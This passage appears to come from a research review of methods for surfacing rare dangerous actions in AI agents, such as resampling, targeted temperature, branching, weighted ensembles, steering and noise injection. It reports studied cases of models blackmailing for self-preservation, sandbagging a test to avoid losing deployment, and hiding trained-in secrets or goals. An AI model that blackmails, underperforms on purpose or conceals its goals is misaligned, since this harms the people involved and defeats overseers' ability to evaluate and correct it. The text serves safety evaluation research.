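importance(Sᵢ) = D[ outcomes without Sᵢ ‖ outcomes with Sᵢ ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of outcomes are identical and grows as they differ more. By this measure, all types of sentence were about equally important. One reason is that a model often repeats the idea of a removed sentence a few sentences later, so removing a sentence once may not remove its idea.

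Macar and colleagues therefore added two measures. A sentence's resilience is the number of times they had to resample before its content stopped reappearing. Importance++ is a stricter version of importance that uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears later.

With the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out, such as one proposing an email that threatens to reveal the affair. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had very little effect. They disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change in the probability of blackmail from about 50% to 46%. The labelling rules make this result more convincing, because they counted plans that emphasized self-preservation as self-preservation sentences, which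 should have made that group look more important.

A developer reading only the text might well have chosen the survival statements as the deciding steps. The researchers caution that finding no evidence of a large effect does not prove that self-preservation plays no part inside the model. They also studied only one scenario closely, and the agent did all its reasoning before acting rather than between tool calls. Another drawback for finding rare actions is that a divergence has no sign, so it shows that a sentence changed the outcomes but not whether it made blackmail more or less likely.

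In a separate experiment on screening job applicants, Macar and colleagues measured how much each sentence raised or lowered the probability of "yes". To save compute, they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, made one continuation from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified, for example, reliably made "no" more likely. This design can show a developer which kinds of thought lead to an action, but not the exact position in a particular rollout where the action is decided.

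Some outcomes have no single deciding step. When Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint towards the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the hint's influence usually built up gradually over the whole reasoning trace. If an action is decided this way, adding randomness at one point would have little effect.

### Restarting an agent between tool calls

Cutting an agent's rollout between turns is harder than cutting a chain of reasoning, because the files and programs the agent was working on must return to their earlier state. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B by replaying the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. They checked that each output matched the original. This worked for 70 of 94 rollouts. The others printed values that changed between runs.

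To find the step at which an agent lost its chance of fixing a bug, Shen and colleagues estimated its probability of success at different points in the rollout. To save computing time, they began with eight continuations at every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they tested the step halfway between, and repeated this until they had located the drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per rollout. Testing every step with 32 continuations, the number they used to confirm the largest drops, would have taken nearly 2,000 for a rollout of typical length.

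Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read 47 failed rollouts and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers fell on the step or short stretch where the chance of success dropped most. A human annotator who read 30 of the rollouts identified it in 2. Some of the measured drops were uncertain, but a more direct check gave a similar result. They tested 95 of the steps that the models had named, with at least 16 continuations on each side of the step, and the chance of success fell by 0.2 or more at only four. Reading a transcript takes little work, but it seems to be a poor way to find deciding steps. However, these were ordinary coding failures, and a dangerous action may be easier to trace than a bad diagnosis.

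Sampling noise can make an unimportant step look decisive. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file but failed when a restarted run opened the documentation instead. The paper notes that one such pair does not show that the choice of file caused the failure. To control for sampling noise, *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces an action and lets the agent continue, then also replays the original action from the same point with fresh samples. It subtracts the second result from the first and counts only the difference as the effect of the replacement.

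### Starting from a rollout that contains the action

Resampling works best where both outcomes are common. Shen and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150. For the résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues chose prompts to which the model said "yes" 46% of the time on average. But if an action has a rate of one in a million, a developer who makes 20 continuations at each of 200 positions in an ordinary rollout has about a 0.4% chance of seeing it even once. The estimated rate will almost certainly be zero at every position, so the deciding step will look like all the others.

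The search is much easier when the developer has a rollout in which the action happened, because q must rise to 1 somewhere in it. If one token was decisive, continuations from before it will almost never contain the action, and continuations from after it almost always will. A binary search over 200 tokens then finds the decisive one in about eight rounds, or 160 continuations at 20 per round. The blackmail experiment started from traces that had already ended in blackmail.

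Even then, if an action depends on several choices, the curve may show only the last ones. In the example with six one-in-ten choices, q is 0.1 after the fifth choice, so 20 continuations have an 88% chance of including the action at least once. After the fourth choice, q is 0.01 and the chance is 18%. After the third, the chance is 2%. The developer would see the curve rise at the last choice or two and might conclude that the earlier ones were irrelevant. Detecting the action from one choice further back takes about ten times as many continuations.

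This approach also requires a rollout that already contains the kind of rare action the developer is looking for. That rollout might come from an incident in real use, a lucky test run, or a perturbed model. If it comes from a perturbed model, the base model has to write the continuations, since otherwise the curve would describe the perturbed agent. Since the developer already has one rare action, knowing the deciding step is most useful for follow-up work, such as finding related actions at the same point or testing whether the same choice goes wrong in similar tasks.

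### Combining entropy with outcomes

Entropy is cheap but imprecise, and resampling is precise but expensive, so an obvious compromise is to use entropy to choose which positions to resample. Pang and colleagues propose such a method, which they call rollout-based forking-token detection:

1. Take the k positions with the highest entropy in a response.
2. At each one, replace the original token with each of the m most likely alternatives.
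3. Have the model write n continuations after each replacement, and record the share whose final answer differs from the original.
4. If that share exceeds a threshold for any alternative, mark the position as a forking token.

The method generates n continuations for each of m alternatives at each of k positions, or k × m × n in total. With ten positions, three alternatives and ten continuations, that is 300, regardless of the response's length. The method discards "company" and "company's" because both lead to the same answer. Pang and colleagues used it to study a model that compares figures in financial reports, so it is untested on agents.

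The method would need two changes before it could find rare actions. The deciding step in the 200-token example would never reach step 2 because its entropy is too low. Also, if the original response contained the rare action, almost any continuation from an earlier point would differ from it, whether or not a token was replaced, so the method would mark every shortlisted position before the deciding step. Subtracting the result for the original token, as *ReplayRCA* does for actions, would fix this second problem.

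*APPO* avoids most of the resampling by using information from training. The method trains agents by restarting them at promising tokens, and it chooses those tokens with a branching score. For each token i, it compares the probabilities that the current model and a slightly older version give to the tokens that follow:

Ωᵢ = exp( Σ γᵈ log ρᵢ₊d )

Here d counts tokens after position i, and ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. The weight γᵈ halves every 32 tokens, so the nearest text counts most. A large Ω means that training has made the text after token i more likely. The branching score is

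Bᵢ = z(Ωᵢ) × z(Hᵢ)

where z expresses a value as the number of standard deviations above or below the rollout's average. Before this step, the method limits Ω to a narrow range around 1, so that a few extreme values do not dominate.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the score by replacing it with plain entropy. Average results on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 58.1 to 56.3 for one model and from 57.9 to 57.0 for another. These are small differences in how well the agents learned, and only indirect evidence that the score finds deciding steps. The formula also, oddly, gives a positive score to a token with below-average entropy and below-average Ω, because it multiplies two negative numbers.

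The main obstacle to using the score to test a finished agent is that it requires two versions of the model. If nobody is training the model, ρ is 1 everywhere, so all tokens have the same Ω and the score cannot rank them. The score is also higher for tokens that lead towards whatever the training favours, which for most agents is success at the task, not a dangerous action.

### Positions fixed by the format

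A developer can also pick some positions from the format of the agent's transcript alone, which requires no measurements and almost no compute. One candidate is the token where the agent names a tool. Another is the start of the text after a tool result, when the agent has new information to react to. An earlier training method that *APPO* uses for comparison restarts agents at high-entropy tokens there.

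An agent's reasoning may largely determine its action before it names a tool. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the opening of an agent's reasoning from one situation, attached it to the prompt of another in which the agent had chosen a different action, and made the agent act at once. Even with only the first tenth of the reasoning, the agent favoured the action from the situation the reasoning came from. Across early, middle and late cuts, that action had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the action the agent had originally chosen under the prompt.

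The prompt can do much to determine an agent's action before any reasoning starts. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) could switch a model between calling a tool and replying in text by changing one verb in the request, for example from "write" to "discuss". *Therefore I am. I Think*, by Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), reports that a simple classifier, given two models' activations just before the first reasoning token, could predict whether they would call a tool. It scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding a vector derived from those activations reversed the decision in up to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none.

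The classifier compared different requests, some of which plainly called for a tool, so its result does not mean that a rare action is decided before the agent starts writing. If an agent runs the same task a million times, the activations before its first token are the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. They can make an action more or less likely, but if it happens in one run and not in the others, the difference has to come from a token the agent sampled or a tool result that varied.

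A developer who can see the full probability distribution at the point where the agent names a tool can read off a dangerous tool's probability, even if it is 10⁻⁶, without waiting for the agent to use it. For an ordinary rollout with 50 tool calls, this takes 50 readings and no continuations, and it shows at which calls the dangerous tool is most likely. This works for actions that the agent decides on as it names the tool. It misses actions that depend on an unusual earlier thought, because the agent never had that thought in an ordinary rollout. It also misses cases where the tool is harmless but its arguments are dangerous, such as the folder to delete.

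## Adding randomness only at the deciding steps

Suppose a developer has found the token where the agent in the 200-token example names its tool. Setting the temperature to 2 at that token, and leaving the other 199 at temperature 1, raises the dangerous tool's probability from 0.1% to 3.1%. The other tokens are still all correct 82% of the time, so about 2.5% of steps are both coherent and dangerous, roughly 30 times the base rate. The best uniform temperature raised that rate by only 17%.

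The gain depends on raising the temperature at the right token. In the example, any other token sampled at temperature 2 is correct only half the time, so raising the temperature at one of them by mistake halves the hit rate, and each further mistake halves it again.

| Tokens at temperature 2 | Coherent dangerous step | Compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| The deciding token | 2.5 × 10⁻² | 31 times |
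| The deciding token and two others | 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 8 times |
| The deciding token and five others | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | slightly below 1 |
| One token, picked at random in each run | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.65 |

A developer who doesn't know where the agent makes the decision would do better to leave the temperature unchanged than to raise it at one random token per run.

Using a high temperature at every token with a min-p threshold of 0.01 did slightly better in this example, but only because the dangerous tool was far more likely than any single junk token. If both had a probability of one in a million, raising the temperature only at the deciding token would still make the tool about a thousand times more likely, as long as junk tokens take up little of the probability there.

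Suppose an action requires six successive choices, each with a one-in-ten chance. Raising the temperature to 2 at only one of those steps makes the action 2.5 times as likely, while raising it at all six makes the action 244 times as likely. The developer therefore has to find every deciding step in this case.

A developer who also knows which tool to worry about can force the agent to call it instead of raising the temperature. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes a similar method for training models to use tools they seldom call, such as a calculator. The method picks a step from a finished rollout, favouring steps where the model gave the tool a higher probability, then forces the tool call there and lets the model continue. In the 200-token example, forcing the dangerous tool would give a coherent dangerous step 82% of the time. This would show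 what the agent does after the call, but not whether it would choose to make the call. Raising the temperature is more useful when the developer knows where a decision falls but not which action to look for.

### Learning where to keep the temperature low

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, trained a small classifier to set the temperature at each token. They wanted varied but correct answers to mathematics problems, which meant sampling freely except where a wrong token would spoil the answer. In one example, a model is adding up the price of some sports gear and has written "So the cleats cost". Its most likely next token, 20, leads to the right total, but sampling 30 leads to a wrong one.

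They define the sampling risk of an unfinished text x as

risk(x) = R(x) − E[ R(x, v) ]

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x leads to the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the average of the same quantity after the model has sampled one more token, v. The risk is near zero where any likely token will do, and near 1 where almost every sampled token ruins the answer. The training takes four steps:

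1. The model answers a set of problems with greedy decoding, and the researchers keep only the correct answers.
2. At each of up to 300 positions in an answer, they force each of the model's most likely next tokens in turn and finish the answer greedily.
3. They check the final answers and label the position as risky or safe.
4. They train a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations at that position, using every layer.

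When the classifier predicts that a position is risky, the model takes its most likely token. At all other positions, it samples at a high temperature with min-p 0.1.

The researchers tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. They varied the temperature, plotted accuracy against the variety of the correct answers, and measured the area under the curve. Selective sampling scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30 on the three sets, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p alone. A method that adjusts the temperature by token entropy scored lower than min-p on all three, further evidence that entropy is an imprecise guide to which tokens matter. About 500 problems were enough to train the classifier, and a classifier trained on one set also helped on another, but each model needs its own.

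Troshin and colleagues measured variety in word sequences, so their result is weak evidence about variety in actions. They also state that they did not measure toxicity or other undesirable properties of the text. Their method, if used unchanged at temperature 2, would miss the dangerous tool in the 200-token example because min-p 0.1 discards it. If the dangerous action counted as a failure at the task, the classifier might learn to remove all randomness at the step where the developer wants more.

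To find rare actions, a developer would have to reverse the labels, marking the positions where an unusual token leads to the dangerous action and raising the temperature only there. Training data would be hard to get because ordinary rollouts seldom contain the rare event, a problem Yang and colleagues point out for learned scores in general. A classifier for a one-in-a-million action would therefore have almost no positive examples. The developer could train on a milder and more common action, such as deleting temporary files without asking, but the model may not decide on the two actions at the same kind of step.

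### Branching after a tool result

Instead of changing the temperature, a developer can continue one rollout in several ways from a promising point. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, use this in a training method called ARPO. In this kind of training, an agent attempts each task several times, and the training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The researchers measured token entropy in agents that used a search engine or ran Python code. It rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and more after search results than after Python output. ARPO therefore looks for places to branch just after tool results:

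1. Out of a budget of M rollouts for a task, the agent runs N from the beginning. ARPO records the entropy of the first few tokens of each.
2. After every tool result, the agent writes a few more tokens. ARPO measures their entropy and computes ΔH, the normalised change since the start of the rollout.
3. ARPO then computes

   P = α + β ΔH

   where α is a base value and β sets how much entropy counts. If P exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent continues from this point in several separate branches. Otherwise it carries on with one.
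4. Branching stops after M − N branches. If the rollouts end before using them all, the agent spends the rest of the budget on new rollouts from the beginning.

The researchers call P a probability, but the rule includes no random draw, so the same entropy change always gives the same decision. With a budget of 16 rollouts, training worked best when eight started from the beginning and eight were branches.

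An agent built on Qwen3-14B and trained with ARPO correctly answered 43.7% of the questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 36.9% for a standard method that starts every rollout from the beginning. In a comparison using a smaller model, ARPO also needed about half as many tool calls during training. The researchers measured whether answers were correct and did not look for dangerous actions.

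Branching just before the deciding token saves the computing time needed to rerun the earlier steps, but it does not make the dangerous choice any more likely. In the 200-token example, each branch still has a 0.1% chance of picking the dangerous tool. If the decision comes at the fortieth of fifty tool calls, each extra attempt takes about a fifth as long as a full rollout, so a developer can run about five times as many attempts in the same computing time. If it comes at the second call, the saving is negligible. A developer could combine the two methods by branching at the deciding step and raising the temperature there.

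Entropy can also lead ARPO to spend its branches badly. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool-call turns came in unbroken runs, some of them six turns long. As a result, 93.4% of ARPO's branches fell on only one to three of the rollouts for a task. Their own method, AEPO, makes each further branch on the same path harder:

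P = (α + γ ΔH)(1 − 0.2 l)

Here γ has the same role as β, and l is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches just before this point. P falls to 40% of its original value after three such branches and to zero after five.

AEPO also sets the number of rollouts that start from the beginning. It first has the agent complete one rollout, then compares the entropy after the question with the average entropy after tool results. If the question leaves the model more uncertain than the tool results do, more rollouts start from the beginning.

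With AEPO, the branches could spread over all eight initial rollouts. The researchers grouped about 7,600 rollouts by text similarity and found 62 clusters, compared with 54 for ARPO. They present this as greater diversity, but the rollouts came from 640 problems, so the clusters may partly reflect the subject of the question rather than the agent's actions. The penalty seems useful in a search for rare actions whether or not entropy is the right signal, because it stops a few odd rollouts from using up the budget.

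It is doubtful whether entropy picks the right steps. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ARPO with a method that branches at random. After training, the ARPO agent fixed 25.4% of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the random-branching agent fixed 24.8%, a difference of three bugs. The paper also compared the methods on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. ARPO beat random branching with a small model, 69.7% to 56.3%, but lost with a larger one, 68.7% to 72.7%.

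Li and colleagues instead propose using progress to choose which rollouts to branch. Every 13 steps, a second model scores each unfinished coding rollout by how promising it looks. The two highest-scoring rollouts each branch into two continuations, and a rollout that scores far below the rest stops early. This raised the share of bugs fixed to 27.2%, but the advantage depends on the settings. Scoring every 15 steps lowered the share to 23.4%, and scoring every 20 steps lowered it to 24.6%.

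A developer looking for dangerous actions could replace the progress score with a risk score. Keeping the progress score could be counterproductive, because it would stop agents that seem to be failing, and a stuck agent may be more likely to try something drastic.

### Moving the budget toward promising text

Branching also distorts how often things appear to happen. If an agent makes eight branches from one odd rollout, whatever follows will look eight times as common as it should. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this with a technique from physics simulations that gives every copy a weight. The model itself stays unchanged:

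1. Start N copies of the prompt, called walkers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every walker by a fixed number of tokens, using its ordinary probabilities.
3. Sort the unfinished texts into groups, so that texts with a similar chance of ending in the rare event are together.
4. Give each group about the same number of walkers by drawing from its texts at random, in proportion to their weights. This copies texts in a small group many times and drops many texts from a large one. Then divide the group's total weight equally among its new walkers.
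5. Repeat until the texts are complete. The total weight of those that contain the event is the estimate of its probability.

The action that takes six one-in-ten choices shows why this can work. Suppose there are 1,000 walkers, grouped by whether they have made every unusual choice so far. About 100 walkers make the first unusual choice, and step 4 turns them into 500 that share a weight of 0.1. About 50 of those make the second, and step 4 turns them into 500 that share a weight of 0.01. After the sixth choice, about 50 walkers have completed the path, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Their weights add up to an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is the correct probability. A thousand ordinary runs would have had only a 0.1% chance of showing the action.

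The method does not help with the 200-token example. Until the agent names its tool, every coherent text has the same 0.1% chance of leading to the dangerous tool, so the method has no basis for ranking one text above another. Weighted ensembles therefore suit actions that build up over several choices. When an action depends on a single unlikely choice, a high temperature at that token is more suitable.

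The best way to sort the texts would be by q, the probability that the text so far will end in the event. Computing q exactly means summing over every possible continuation, as Yang and colleagues note. Liu and colleagues need only a rough substitute, because they prove that the estimate is right on average however the texts are grouped. A poor grouping does make the estimate noisier.

They tried two substitutes. The first was a toxicity classifier's score for the unfinished text, which is not very informative early on, when nothing toxic has appeared yet. The second was the model's activations, which they sorted into clusters of similar vectors. The version that worked best used activations for the early part of the text and the score later.

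The main test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. For one prompt, about 1.05 million ordinary samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the method's results with 14,336 samples per run. Its first row is calculated from the probability above.

| How the texts were grouped | Share of final stories that were toxic | Runs that found no toxic story | Sampling efficiency |
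|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.001% | about 84% | 1 |
| At random | 0.1% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 97.3% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By activations, then by score | 76.7% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The last column compares how many samples ordinary sampling would need for an equally precise estimate. Sorting by toxicity score filled the output with toxic stories but estimated their probability less efficiently than ordinary sampling. A developer who only wants examples could still use it, but the method copies text, so many of the stories would share an opening, and thousands of them may contain only a few distinct cases.

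Liu and colleagues also rank methods by how close they came to the reference probability. But that probability is based on about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so differences of a few percentage points between methods mean little.

The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which has safety training. The researchers gave it harmful requests from StrongREJECT and took 1,024 samples per run. The table shows how often its answers were harmful in three categories.

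| Category | Ordinary sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.6% |

The estimates were more accurate than those from the two comparison methods, one of which was the steering method of Angell and colleagues. But the weighted ensemble hardly helped find harmful answers, and none of these events was very rare. Both experiments used single-turn text. With an agent, every copied walker would also need its own copy of the files and programs the agent was working on.

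Developers of agents could also reuse their samples if they realise, after reading some rollouts, that another kind of action is dangerous too. Because every sample comes from the base model, they could count the same weighted samples again under a broader definition. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after a run, which made the event more than six times as common. Estimates from the versions that sorted by activations were off by only 1% to 2%, while those from the two comparison methods, whose sampling targeted the original event, were off by about 60%.

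### Steering an agent toward uncertainty

All these methods act through the tokens the agent writes, so they fail if the agent has already settled on an action, as it had by the seventeenth round of the two-button game described earlier. Rahn and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's activations with a method they call entropic activation steering.

They first let the agent play a number of games and saved its activations at one layer, at the last token of the prompt before each decision. They also estimated the action entropy h for each prompt, and then computed a steering vector:

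u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₖₜ (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ)

Here zₖₜ is the activation vector in round t of game k, z̄ₖ is the average over that game, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Subtracting the average removes whatever is particular to one game. The differences from the average add up to zero within each game, so a game with constant entropy contributes nothing. The resulting vector points from rounds where the agent's choice was settled toward rounds where it was uncertain.

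During new games, the researchers added βu to the activations at the same layer at every token the agent wrote, usually with β = 2. The intervention is therefore specific to one direction in the model's activations, but not to any particular step in the rollout.

Increasing β raised the action entropy well before the agent stopped producing valid actions, and the steered agent was much slower to settle on one button. Its reasoning also changed. In one example, the unsteered agent called its latest score for Button 2 a significant improvement and pressed Button 2 again. Given the same history, the steered agent wrote that both buttons' results seemed variable and decided to try Button 1 again. Over many games, words such as "superior", "maximize" and "reinforces" stood out in the unsteered agent's thoughts, while "variance", "volatile" and "uncertainty" stood out in the steered agent's.

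To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the vector. The shuffled vector did not change action entropy. A vector from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and a vector from the slot machine prompt worked in the button game. The method also worked on a second model, DBRX.

Rahn and colleagues conclude that the models have an explicit representation of uncertainty about their actions. But the agent's action entropy fell as each game went on, so the vector may partly encode being early in the game, when the agent has little history to go on. Such a vector would also make the agent explore more, and the tests with the shuffled vector and the slot machines don't rule this out.

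The main gap in the evidence on rare actions is that both buttons were harmless and common choices. In an agent that could delete a database, the same vector might only make it uncertain between two safe actions. Steering also changes how the agent weighs the same evidence, so a dangerous action found this way could depend on uncertainty the base model would not have had.

### When the agent returns to its original plan

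A change at the right step can still fail if the agent corrects itself later. The most relevant evidence comes from a second part of the blackmail study, in which Macar and colleagues tested whether inserting sentences into the model's reasoning traces could stop it from taking the action. The traces came from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, for example, or raised ethical considerations or other options. For each trace, the researchers used the five positions where a sentence had mattered most in their earlier measurements.

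Some of the sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. These barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail. The researchers also had the model write many possible next sentences at the same position and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether.

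The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted locally after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the model's own. Handwritten sentences therefore often changed the agent's next few words without changing what it finally did. The researchers observed that the model often ignored or quickly overrode them.

When randomness at a single step produces a very unlikely token or sentence, the model may treat it as text it did not write, and the agent may return to its usual behaviour a few sentences later. This risk is greatest in the middle of long reasoning and smallest when the program around the model executes the action immediately, since a deleted database stays deleted even if the agent then returns to its usual behaviour.

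The experiment also started with traces that ended in blackmail and tried to prevent it, whereas a search for rare actions tries to produce them. Prevention is probably easier, because if an action depends on six choices, changing any one of them stops it, but producing it takes all six. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95, which excludes the least likely sentences.

*SafeBranch* (2026) also branches around unsafe actions, in agents that operate in physical or simulated environments. The system checks each proposed action against safety rules before the agent executes it, then checks the whole episode at the end. If it finds a violation, a second model suggests a repair and, if necessary, picks an earlier step to return to. The agent tries again from there, and the system uses the resulting pairs of branches to train safer behaviour. Like the blackmail study, *SafeBranch*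 starts from an unsafe action and searches for a safe alternative.

A developer could run the same kind of search in reverse, using the model's own sentences. At a deciding step, the base model would write, say, twenty possible next sentences, and the developer would continue from the one that leans most toward the dangerous action. Each choice can make a line of thought up to about twenty times as common, and every sentence is still one the base model wrote in that situation.

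## Random noise and unsupervised steering vectors

The methods in the previous section all need some information about where to look. Raising the temperature at a deciding step requires knowing where that step is, and steering an agent toward uncertainty requires measuring its uncertainty first. Without such information, a developer can still disturb the model's activations and see what happens. The crudest disturbance is random noise. A more refined one is an unsupervised steering vector, a fixed vector that the developer finds by maximising its effect on the model's later layers, without specifying a behaviour in advance. Noise takes almost no computing to generate, so it is the natural control. A learned vector is worth the extra computing only if it finds actions that noise of the same size does not.

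### Noise in activations and weights

To add noise to activations, a developer picks a layer and replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h + ε

where each number in ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer can draw new noise at every token, or draw one vector and add it at every token, which makes it a steering vector with a random direction. Noise can also go into the weights. In that case the developer usually draws it once, before the rollout, and every token then comes from the same slightly damaged model.

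A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities and leaves the choices at successive tokens independent. A fixed disturbance changes the probabilities consistently throughout the rollout, so it can push the agent in the same direction many times. If an action needs six successive one-in-ten choices, and some disturbance happens to raise each to one in five, the action becomes 64 times as likely.

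A random disturbance is unlikely to point in such a useful direction, because activations have many dimensions. In the toy customer-service agent, the activations had only two numbers, and moving the first by 1 made a refusal much more likely. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a random vector typically moves them along any particular direction by about 1/64 of its length, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. The vector would need a length of about 64 to move them by 1, and half the time it would move them the wrong way. The rest of the vector would disturb the model's other computations. Weak noise therefore tends to do nothing, strong noise tends to produce gibberish, and the useful range between them can be narrow.

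### Noise against deliberate underperformance

The most encouraging results for noise come from models that hide their abilities. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores worse on a test than it could. They reasoned that noise would sometimes disrupt whatever made the model underperform while leaving enough of its ability intact for the score to rise, whereas noise should only lower an honest model's score.

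They added noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, up to a standard deviation of 0.01, beyond which the models became incoherent. They repeated each sweep with five random draws and computed an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. The table shows some of the results. Some models underperformed because the prompt told them to. Others had a password lock, meaning that their developers had fine-tuned them to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password.

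| Model | Reason for underperforming | Test | φ, normal | φ, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction | Science questions, multiple choice | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | School maths, written answers | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | School maths, written answers | 1.14 | 1.80 |
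| DeepSeek-7B | Password lock | School maths, written answers | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | A note it read during the task | School maths, written answers | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The multiple-choice ratios can be misleading. A model that picks wrong answers on purpose may score far below chance, so noise that only makes it guess will raise its score. A tenfold rise could mean going from 2% to 20%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Written maths answers don't have this problem because they are very hard to guess, and noise helped there too.

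The useful noise strength varied between models. On one multiple-choice test, the best standard deviation was 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B, so a developer would have to repeat the sweep for each model. The best score also kept rising as the researchers increased the number of draws from one to 100.

The Mistral Large test is the closest of these to an agent at work. The system prompt told the model to do its best, and the model opened files to find the test. One file held a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. Without noise, Mistral Large got 66.6% of 30 problems right. In one wrong answer, it reasoned that answering correctly might put its deployment at risk. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right, and their reasoning never mentioned the incentive.

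The researchers themselves wrote the tool call that opened the file, so that the model would always see the note, and they measured maths answers rather than tool choice. The two perfect scores were also the best from a whole sweep. More importantly, noise stopped the model from doing something, which, as in the blackmail study, is probably easier than making it do something. Noise may therefore help find dangerous actions that an agent would readily take if a fragile habit of caution didn't hold it back, but there is less reason to expect it to produce a plan the agent hardly ever forms.

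### Noise and temperature on the same models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried both noise and high temperature on models they had trained to keep secrets. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another tailored its answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A third followed an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but refused to decode it. The researchers asked for the secrets directly and gave each response to a smaller model, which tried to guess the secret.

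None of the many combinations of layer and noise strength tested improved the guesses significantly. A higher temperature helped slightly with the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but only because the responses became less coherent. Some contained stray clues, such as an emoji associated with one gender. In others, the model ignored the question and followed its hidden instruction.

When the researchers started the model's response with words such as "My secret is:", the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Random noise had failed to elicit these easily obtained outputs. Adding noise to the prewritten opening helped with the secret word but made the opening less effective for the other two secrets.

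Noise did somewhat better in an earlier test, on a model whose developers had given it a hidden goal and trained it not to reveal it. The testers added one random vector to the middle layers at every token and asked the model about its odd behaviour. At the best strength they tried, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, a developer would need about 430 answers with noise, or about 2,000 without it (assuming a rate of 0.15%). That is a useful reduction for little effort, but with a similar fivefold gain on a one-in-a-million action, the developer would still need about 600,000 runs for the same chance.

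Both experiments may understate the effect of noise, because the models were trained specifically to avoid the subject. Noise might leave that trained avoidance intact but disrupt secrecy that depends on several steps of reasoning, like Mistral Large's decision to hold back.

### Searching for directions that matter

Instead of drawing vectors at random, a developer can search for those with the largest effect. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ to the activations at an early source layer and measure how much the activations change at a later target layer. They look for the θ that maximises

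Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q)

while keeping the length of θ fixed at R. Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the target-layer activation vector at token t of prompt i with θ added, Zᵢₜ(0) is the same vector without it, and the double bars stand for length. Often there is only one prompt.

The exponent p sets whether the search favours a small change at many tokens or a large change at a few. Suppose one vector shifts the target activations by 1 at each of four tokens, and another shifts them by 2 at a single token. With p = 2, both score 4 before the outer exponent is applied. With p = 4, the first still scores 4 but the second scores 16. Setting p = 4 favours concentrated changes, which seems suited to actions that depend on a single deciding step. But Mack and Turner found that much larger values of p tended to give vectors that either did nothing or produced gibberish.

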